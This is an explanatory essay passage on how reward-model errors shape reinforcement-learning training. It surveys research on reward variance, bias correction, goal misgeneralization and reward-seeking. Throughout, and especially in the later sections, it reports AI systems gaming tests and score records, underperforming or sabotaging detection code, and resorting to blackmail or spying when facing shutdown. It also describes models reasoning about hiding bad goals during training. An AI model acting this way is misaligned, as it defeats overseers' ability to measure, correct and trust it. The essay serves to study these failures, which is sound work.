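Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own outputs for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two outputs drawn at random. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

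(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The limit applies to true reward as well as to the proxy. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so training can't start slowly and then quickly speed up.

For example, one reward model might score each of the coding agent's outcomes at U/20, which gives the full fix 0.5 and the altered record −1. Another also scores the altered record at −1, but scores the other four outcomes between 0.97 and 1.00, in the right order. Both have perfect accuracy, but under the reference policy above, the second has 1/625 of the first one's variance, so its minimum training time is about 8.5 times as long. Stretching the second model's scale wouldn't fix this if rewards have to stay between −1 and 1, because the altered record is already at −1.

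Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model that gets almost no rankings right can train a policy quickly if it gives one good output a much higher reward than every other output. In their main experiment, they put several rewards on a common scale and then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on them. A separate reward model served as the ground truth.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on outputs from other models |
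|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted to the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy fitted to other models' outputs | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The last reward raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even raised true reward more than training on the ground truth. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on other models' outputs but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking.

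After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated with it at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one whose rewards the researchers had deliberately flattened, so they don't show that accuracy is usually harmful.

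Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. The least accurate of the four produced the most variance and the largest rise in proxy reward, but not the largest rise in true reward. A single leaderboard therefore can't identify the best reward model for every policy. Best-of-n sampling is a partial exception. It uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

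### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify them by their effect on training instead. Their theory covers a single prompt, a finite list of outputs, exact gradients and very small training steps. The policy is a linear softmax: each output has a score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and a higher score makes the output more probable. If the outputs share no features, each score changes at the rate

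probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training therefore makes an output more likely only if its reward is above the policy's average, and a common output starts with an advantage over a rare one. The classes of error follow from these two facts. In the examples below, the average reward is 4.

| Error in the reward | Effect on training | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
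| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking | Code that only satisfies the tests scores 10 and a full fix scores 9 |
| A common bad output scores above average but below the best | Harmful: training can stall there | Deleting the failing feature scores 6 |
| A bad output has the wrong score, but one below average | Usually benign | Deleting a file scores 1 instead of −10 |
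| A very improbable output has the wrong score | Benign for a limited time | A one-in-a-billion exploit scores 10 |
| A common, mediocre output scores too low | Can be beneficial | A partial fix scores 0 instead of 5 |

The last case is the most surprising, because an inaccurate reward can train the agent better than an accurate one. Suppose an agent makes no change on 60 percent of tasks, a partial fix on 39 percent and a full fix on 1 percent, with accurate rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The average reward is 2.05, so the partial fix's score rises at a rate of 0.39 × 2.95 = 1.15 and the full fix's at only 0.01 × 7.95 = 0.08. The agent may settle on partial fixes, and once it produces almost nothing else, the gradient nearly vanishes. If the partial fix gets a reward of 0 instead, the average drops to 0.1 and only the full fix's score rises.

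Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre output can delay the policy from reaching the best output for arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the best output starts with probability q, escaping the mediocre output takes time of at least order q^(−14/13), compared with at most order 1/q when the mediocre output has a low reward. The result assumes that the outputs share no features. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar enough, lowering the probability of the first also lowers that of the second, and the policy may never reach the best output. Partial fixes often contain much of the code of a full fix, so giving them a lower reward may not help.

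An experiment with language models also gave mixed results. Each prompt included two formatting rules. One reward gave half a point for each rule obeyed, and the other gave a full point only for obeying both. When the model initially obeyed one rule much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In some cases the opposite happened.

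The benign class for improbable outputs also has a limit that matters for safety. Let Δ be the largest error on a set of outputs and B the largest length of any output's feature vector. Shang and colleagues' proposition compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward. The probabilities that the two resulting policies give to any set of outputs differ by at most ε up to time T if the initial probability of the misjudged outputs is at most

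2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Time here means the number of training steps multiplied by their size. If B = 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the error is as large as possible (Δ = 2) and ε = 1 percent, then the initial probability must be below 1 in 2.2 million for T = 1 and below 1 in 49 billion for T = 2. Because the guarantee weakens so quickly as training continues, it is compatible with the earlier calculation in which strong optimization made a one-in-a-billion exploit almost certain.

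Shang and colleagues used the classes to design a harm-aware ranking accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected output still scores below the policy's average reward, since training is unlikely to make such outputs more common. They trained four language models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the gain in true reward. The harm-aware version usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the training set.

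### When correcting one bias feeds another

Developers often find a specific fault in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and correct for it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that this correction can shift the policy towards another fault. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a public reward model, subtracting up to 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens of output.

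| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

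Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens to true reward and to the biases it didn't target:

| True reward | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No test on a fixed set of outputs can reliably tell success from overcorrection, substitution or success with a side effect, even if the testers know the true reward of every output in the set. The proof constructs four cases with identical test data and the same correction but different starting policies, and each case ends in a different one of these four outcomes.

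Testers can distinguish the cases by testing outputs from policies trained before and after the correction, provided they know the true reward and track every bias that matters. This second result nearly restates the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. In practice, if the tests find no substitution, that rules it out only among the biases the testers tracked.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the correction worked. They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers on one benchmark, and in three of these models the new bias was stronger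 than the original.

### Repairing a proxy with human preferences

A developer who finds a fault doesn't have to guess at a correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep a hand-written proxy and learn a term to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects human preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and refits the correction to all the preferences so far. The loss has three parts. The first is the ordinary preference loss. The second keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs the proxy ranked wrongly, and keeps the correction near zero for the preferred behaviour, so that the method mainly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour.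 The last two parts fade over the rounds in case the proxy's errors aren't mostly overestimates.

The coding agent's first policy would alter the score record. People would prefer the reference policy's partial fixes, and the correction would lower the reward for altering the record to below 5. The next policy would write code that only satisfies the tests, and the correction would lower that reward too. The third would produce full fixes, which people prefer and the proxy already ranks above partial ones. Each round exposes the exploit the previous one had hidden, but only if the people comparing the outputs can recognize it.

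If the best policy under the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, a theorem guarantees that this policy is at least as good as the reference policy, though that guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. Roughly, people have already compared the two policies, and a reward that fits their answers wouldn't still favour a worse policy. The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy, that people compare every relevant pair without error, and that they judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible.

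Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks, with simulated preferences and three training runs per task. The method ended up outperforming the reference policy on all four. On every task except traffic control, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and penalizing departures from the reference policy. Removing the two extra parts of the loss made the results worse and less stable.

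The simulated raters made some random errors and judged total reward, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove limits on total regret, but for a version with more exploration that they didn't test. When they trained longer on the repaired rewards, performance held steady or improved in traffic control and the pandemic simulation, but eventually got worse in glucose control. Developers therefore need to retest a repaired reward whenever they optimize it harder.

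### A checking procedure

These results suggest checking a reward model in the following order:

1. **Test before training.** Draw outputs from the policy that training will start from, and ask experts to compare them. Record ranking accuracy and reward variance on these outputs, and inspect bad outputs that score above the policy's average. Add known exploits that the sample missed.
2. **Re-label samples from the trained policy.** Optimize a little at a time in an isolated environment, and save each version. Ask experts to score a random sample from each one without seeing the proxy rewards. Track biases such as length, confidence and flattery, including any that the developers haven't tried to correct.
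3. **Compare the two scores.** For each version, set the change in average proxy reward beside the change in the experts' average score.
4. **Stop or repair.** Continue only while both scores rise. If the experts' score falls, return to the best saved version, and either stop there or repair the reward and start again with new samples. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with a starting policy from a different model family.

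The coding agent from the discussion of weak optimization shows what the comparison can reveal. On 1 percent of tasks, the agent initially writes code that only satisfies the tests. The optimization pressure is λ.

| λ | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | Share of code that only satisfies the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 12% |
| 3 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 51% |

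Before training, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no such code. At λ = 1, a sample of the same size would contain about 12 examples, so a little optimization makes the fault much easier to find. Between λ = 1 and λ = 3, the proxy reward rises by half a point while true utility falls by 5.7. With 100 expert scores per version, the standard error of the measured drop in utility is about 0.9, so the company would almost certainly notice it.

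The company should then return to the λ = 1 version. If it repairs the reward so that code which merely passes the tests scores 4 instead of 10, retraining at λ = 3 would produce full fixes on nearly every task.

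## Whether a trained AI pursues its reward at all

The limits on regret given so far hold for an AI whose policy earns the highest expected reward, or close to it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such an AI. If Turner is right, a reward with serious errors can still train an agent that behaves well. A faultless reward can also train an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

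### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient training, where the policy usually does not receive the reward as an input. Turner argues that the reward only strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded actions.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is then processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens rules such as grabbing any trash in the centre of view. It doesn't strengthen an interest in the button, because no computation about the button contributed to the action. If the robot later learns that button presses change its behaviour, Turner still expects a robot that cares about clearing up trash to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

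Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. People expect such agents partly because some learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest return. The proofs assume that the algorithm takes every state into account, including states that no sensible agent would enter. Suppose an extremely rewarding drug is available on the other side of the world. An algorithm that keeps a table of values for all states will eventually send the agent to get it, but a person who never tries the drug never learns to want it.

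Another reason to expect a trained AI to pursue reward is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but few people pursue that for its own sake.

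The coding agent shows how much this could relax the standard. Suppose it learns to produce full fixes before it has write access to the score record, and keeps producing them afterwards. The largest error in its reward is 120. It gets a reward of 9, which is 91 points below the 100 it could now get by altering the record, so the earlier limit for imperfect training, 2ε + δ, allows a regret of up to 331. Its actual regret is zero. The 100 points for an altered record never affected the agent, because it never altered the record in training.

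On this view, a developer should worry most about errors that the agent encounters in training. If the agent altered the record even once during training, the simplest policy-gradient rule would weight that task about eleven times as heavily as one that ended in a full fix. Turner therefore advises keeping an agent away from its reward button until it can understand what pressing the button would do to it.

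Turner qualified the argument in 2025, writing that he hadn't originally understood how pretraining on text could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If such thoughts help the model score well, training can strengthen them like any others. He now treats whether a trained model pursues reward as an empirical question.

### Robust grading

Turner extended the argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*. The essay criticizes a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what people want very accurately, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner calls the first step robust grading. The objective has to be so accurate because the resulting AI searches for whatever the objective scores highest.

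If a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, an AI that cares about the estimates may do best by choosing a plan that fools the grader. An AI that cares about diamonds has no reason to choose a plan that does only that. Turner compares this to a mother who can make her child care either about working hard or about her opinion of how hard the child works. A child who cares about her opinion has a reason to learn what deceives her.

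Turner is 95 percent confident that any such objective has inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to what it should measure. A superintelligent AI would be searching through possible plans, and the number of these grows exponentially with their length. Turner adds that nobody has written an objective such an AI could safely maximize, even for a task as modest as duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

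The more plans an AI searches through, the more its grader tends to overrate the one it scores highest. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The grader will overrate the highest-scoring of three plans by about 0.85 points on average, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 4.9. Errors on very strange plans could be far larger than a bell curve predicts.

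Turner objects to making the grade itself the goal, but not to all use of graders. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded them, but still wants the fun rather than the grade.

Turner would instead start with a pretrained model and reward it for collecting diamonds, so that it develops habits of decision-making that concern diamonds. He expects a thoughtful agent of this kind to avoid plans that might fool its own judgement, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds. On this view, the reward has to strengthen the right computations during training, but it doesn't need to give the right score to every plan the agent might later consider. It therefore doesn't need to match what people want in every reachable state, let alone everywhere.

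### Replies from Shah and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's proposal only changes the form of the problem. Whatever goes on inside a capable AI, something selects its plans very strongly, and anyone arguing that the AI is safe has to explain why that selection favours good outcomes. An AI that seeks high grades may trick the grader, while one with its own values may value something slightly different from what its developers intended. Shah imagined a child who learns to value hard challenges instead of education, and so keeps taking harder courses and getting worse grades.

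Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Many separate triggers lead a person to seek out candy, and someone who lost one of them would still like candy. But if an AI searches for the plan with the highest grade, a single badly overrated plan can ruin the outcome.

Shah agreed that losing a trigger would do little harm, but worried about a different mistake, in which a trainer takes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the plan that produced them. The AI could then come to value such pictures, and it would pursue them with all its ability. Shah also pointed out that a grader can have errors and still be good enough, as long as the AI it grades can't exploit them. This is close to the standard of agreement on reachable states.

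Another participant thought Turner still had the stronger argument, because an AI that aims for high evaluations can go wrong in two ways. The evaluator may have the wrong values, or the evaluations may not accurately reflect what the evaluator values. Shah expected any method that could instil the right values to also deal with most of the evaluation errors.

The two positions imply the same reward standard for the states that an agent visits in training. If the coding agent gets 10 points for code that only satisfies the tests, training strengthens whatever produced that code, whether it was a desire for points or a habit of copying expected outputs. The positions differ on reward errors that the agent first encounters after training. On Turner's account, a developer can tolerate those errors if the agent has acquired good values. Shah objects that the developer then needs evidence about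 the agent's values, which checking the reward can't provide.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the alignment of brain-like reinforcement learning systems, thought that Turner's objection applied to simple graders that never change and have to judge an enormous range of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion graded patterns could lose a few of them and still work as well. Byrnes also doubted that giving an AI direct values removes the conflict. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer will still see it exploit the difference, even though no part of the AI is trying to fool another. After they discussed it, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on his own unclear writing and clarified that he meant AIs whose main or only goal is the grader's output.

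Byrnes gives a more general warning in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who propose agents that learn mostly from their own experience. The agents' rewards would be built from measurements such as exam results or steps walked, and adjusted by user feedback. Byrnes points out that an agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward also included the user's reported satisfaction, the agent could increase its reward by forcing the user to report being satisfied.

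The agents Byrnes has in mind choose plans with a value function, a network that predicts how much reward a plan will lead to. When a plan brings more or less reward than the network predicted, training corrects the prediction. Experience therefore moves the agent's judgement towards what the reward function actually rewards, even where that function is mistaken.

Such an agent may still not pursue reward, because its value function can be wrong about plans it has never tried. Byrnes notes that many people avoid addictive drugs even though their brains would find them rewarding. Reward also corrects the value function only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function. Byrnes's account therefore supports a strict standard for the reward on anything the agent can try repeatedly, but even an accurate reward isn't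 enough for irreversible plans.

Developers currently deal with bad behaviour by changing the reward or the training tasks and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an AI can anticipate the changes and hide what it is doing. It does seem to work on ordinary cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and above 10 percent for models from several other companies. A low rate is good for users, but the model could be avoiding cheating in general or could have learned which kinds of cheating go unrewarded.

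### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but in training it had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

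If R equals U in every state, ε is zero, so the 2ε + δ limit on regret becomes δ, the agent's shortfall in expected reward. Training can make δ small on the training levels, but it doesn't limit δ on other levels, where the guarantee fails and the agent may miss every coin.

The same thing could happen to the coding agent. Suppose the company's tests during training are so thorough that only a working program can pass them, and the reward equals true utility. "Make the program work" and "make the tests pass" then earn the same reward, and the agent may learn either goal. If a customer's tests are weak, an agent that learned the second goal will write code that passes them but doesn't work. The original reward would give that code −5, but training has ended, so the score has no effect.

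Even a reward that matches what people want in every situation therefore doesn't ensure good behaviour. The developer also needs training tasks in which an agent pursuing one of the most likely wrong goals would earn less reward than one pursuing the right goal. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. For the coding agent, the company could include tasks with weak tests and have experts score the results.

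It is hard to predict which wrong goals an AI is likely to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each consisting of one or more tasks in sequence. They observed the agents in over 250 environments unlike those used in training and identified salient features as an influence on how the agents generalize. In CoinRun, going to the end of the level is presumably easier to learn than going to a small coin.

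### One exploited reward, two kinds of agent

What an agent learns from exploiting an error in its reward can depend on what its instructions say about that behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They further trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that they knew allowed such cheating.

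At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to do much worse on tests of other misconduct, including deception and cooperation with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, although nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage.

The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99 percent of tasks, but its misconduct on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. They argue that a model learns from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so training it to cheat strengthens both. Permission weakens the association, because a model that cheats when told it may isn't breaking any rule.

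The reward and the exploit were the same in both runs, so a standard that measures only the gap between R and U would rate them the same. A developer who can't close an exploit may be able to limit how far the damage spreads by stating that the exploit is allowed. The reward is still flawed, since the agent still learns to produce code that doesn't work.

The damage was narrower from the start in a later Anthropic experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly. The model often cheated on graded tasks. On tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could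 get it to do things it would otherwise refuse by telling it that a grader would score the result and making the grader clearly visible.

Hacker Opus seems to pursue the grader's approval only where it perceives a grader. The reward for such a model has to be most accurate in situations that look like graded tasks, including any that arise after training. The company with the coding agent should be especially careful if customers run automatic tests on the agent's work, because the agent may see each set of tests as another grader.

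What a model learns from rewards can also depend on its earlier training. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment in which a team led by Chloe Li started with two identical models. The team trained one on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. It then trained both models to state those preferences. Afterwards, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred affordable products in areas such as art and fashion.

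Li's team also used documents that explained a developer's intended values. They tested models in scenarios where the model learned that it would soon be shut down and could resort to blackmail or spying. The documents and the training that followed cut the average rate of misconduct from 54 to 7 percent in one model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. The team hasn't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, which may put more pressure on the model.

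Some evidence suggests that good behaviour spreads under reinforcement learning too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. These examples were only a small share of the training, but the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*. Training on health data alone also reduced reward hacking elsewhere.

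If good behaviour can spread this far, developers may not need to check a reward in every reachable state. But they can't assume it will, because MacDiarmid and colleagues saw bad behaviour spread just as readily, and whether it did depended mostly on a single line in the prompt.

### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Turner and his critics agree that training strengthens whatever leads to reward, so both need a way to predict which motivations will do so. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a motivation as a pattern in the AI's thinking that favours actions the AI expects to lead to some result. Training strengthens such a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it causes is rewarded. A desire for reward leads to rewarded behaviour directly, but a desire to write working code may do so equally well.

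Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Suppose each training step multiplies the share of every behaviour by 1 + η × (its reward − the average reward), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then

change in the average trait = η × covariance of the trait with reward

The covariance is positive if behaviour that shows the trait tends to earn more reward. For example, suppose the coding agent fully fixes half its tasks, earning 9 points each, and makes no change on the rest, earning 0. It thinks about the scorer's checks beforehand on 80 percent of the tasks it fixes and 40 percent of the rest, or 60 percent overall. The covariance is 0.9, so with η = 0.1, one step raises that overall share from 60 to 69 percent, even though the reward gives no points for such thoughts.

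*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation where reward depends only on the quality of an action. The actions also had a second trait that didn't affect reward but was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action showed the trait, training couldn't change it. That supports Turner's point that a reward for altering the score record has no effect on an agent that never alters it.

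The variety of training tasks affects which traits stay correlated with reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, noting that a broad set of tasks could all reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task-specific habit would be reinforced by only one task.

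A simplified example shows how the advantage arises. Suppose training includes N kinds of task in equal numbers, and the agent can succeed in either of two ways:

- It can use a habit that works on only one kind of task. At first, it does this on 10 percent of its attempts at that kind.
- It can work out what the scorer checks and supply that, which works on every kind. At first, it does this on 0.1 percent of attempts.

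Both earn the same reward, and everything else earns nothing. As in the softmax model that Shang and colleagues use, training raises the score of each successful behaviour in proportion to its probability. Every task can strengthen reasoning about the scorer, but only one task in N can strengthen a particular habit. Reasoning about the scorer therefore gains faster if

0.1% > 10% / N

or, in other words, if there are more than 100 kinds of task. Its lead then grows, because a more probable behaviour also gets more reinforcement, and with enough training it displaces the habits. If the agent initially reasons about the scorer a tenth as often, the number of kinds has to be ten times as large. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, with a boundary that is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

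This creates a difficulty for developers who use variety to prevent goal misgeneralization. Moving the coin in CoinRun helps because running to the end of the level no longer always earns the reward. As developers break more of these accidental links, fewer goals do well on every task. The intended goal is one of them if the reward is accurate in all the training tasks. If the reward is wrong in some tasks, an agent that seeks reward does better than one that pursues the intended goal. A less accurate reward may therefore be good enough for training on narrow tasks, at the risk that the agent learns a goal that fails elsewhere. Broad training needs a reward closer to the strict standards.

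Current models show some signs of being motivated to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that they routinely write expected test answers into their code or play down problems to get better scores, though their behavior is not yet fully consistent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares an AI that just wants good scores with a schemer, which seeks them only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking good scores. Training never uses that reasoning, so it might fade and leave an AI that just wants good scores.

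Direct tests of reward-seeking have given mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but didn't find the effect. The two experiments used different models and training, so this result doesn't contradict the prediction about variety, but it shows that reinforcement learning on such tasks doesn't always produce the effect. A developer would therefore have to test each model.

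A model may also consider how training will change it. Apollo Research, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's survey *Misaligned!*, found that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons that a bad action during training could make similar actions more likely later, and considers what kind of agent it wants to become. It did this unprompted, though the researchers detected such reasoning in only one or two of every thousand runs. Turner's robot avoids its reward button for much the same reason. Apollo Research regards GLM-5.3's reasoning as a warning sign, because a model with bad goals could use it to behave well throughout training and keep those goals. Training would then have no bad behaviour to correct, even with a perfectly accurate reward.
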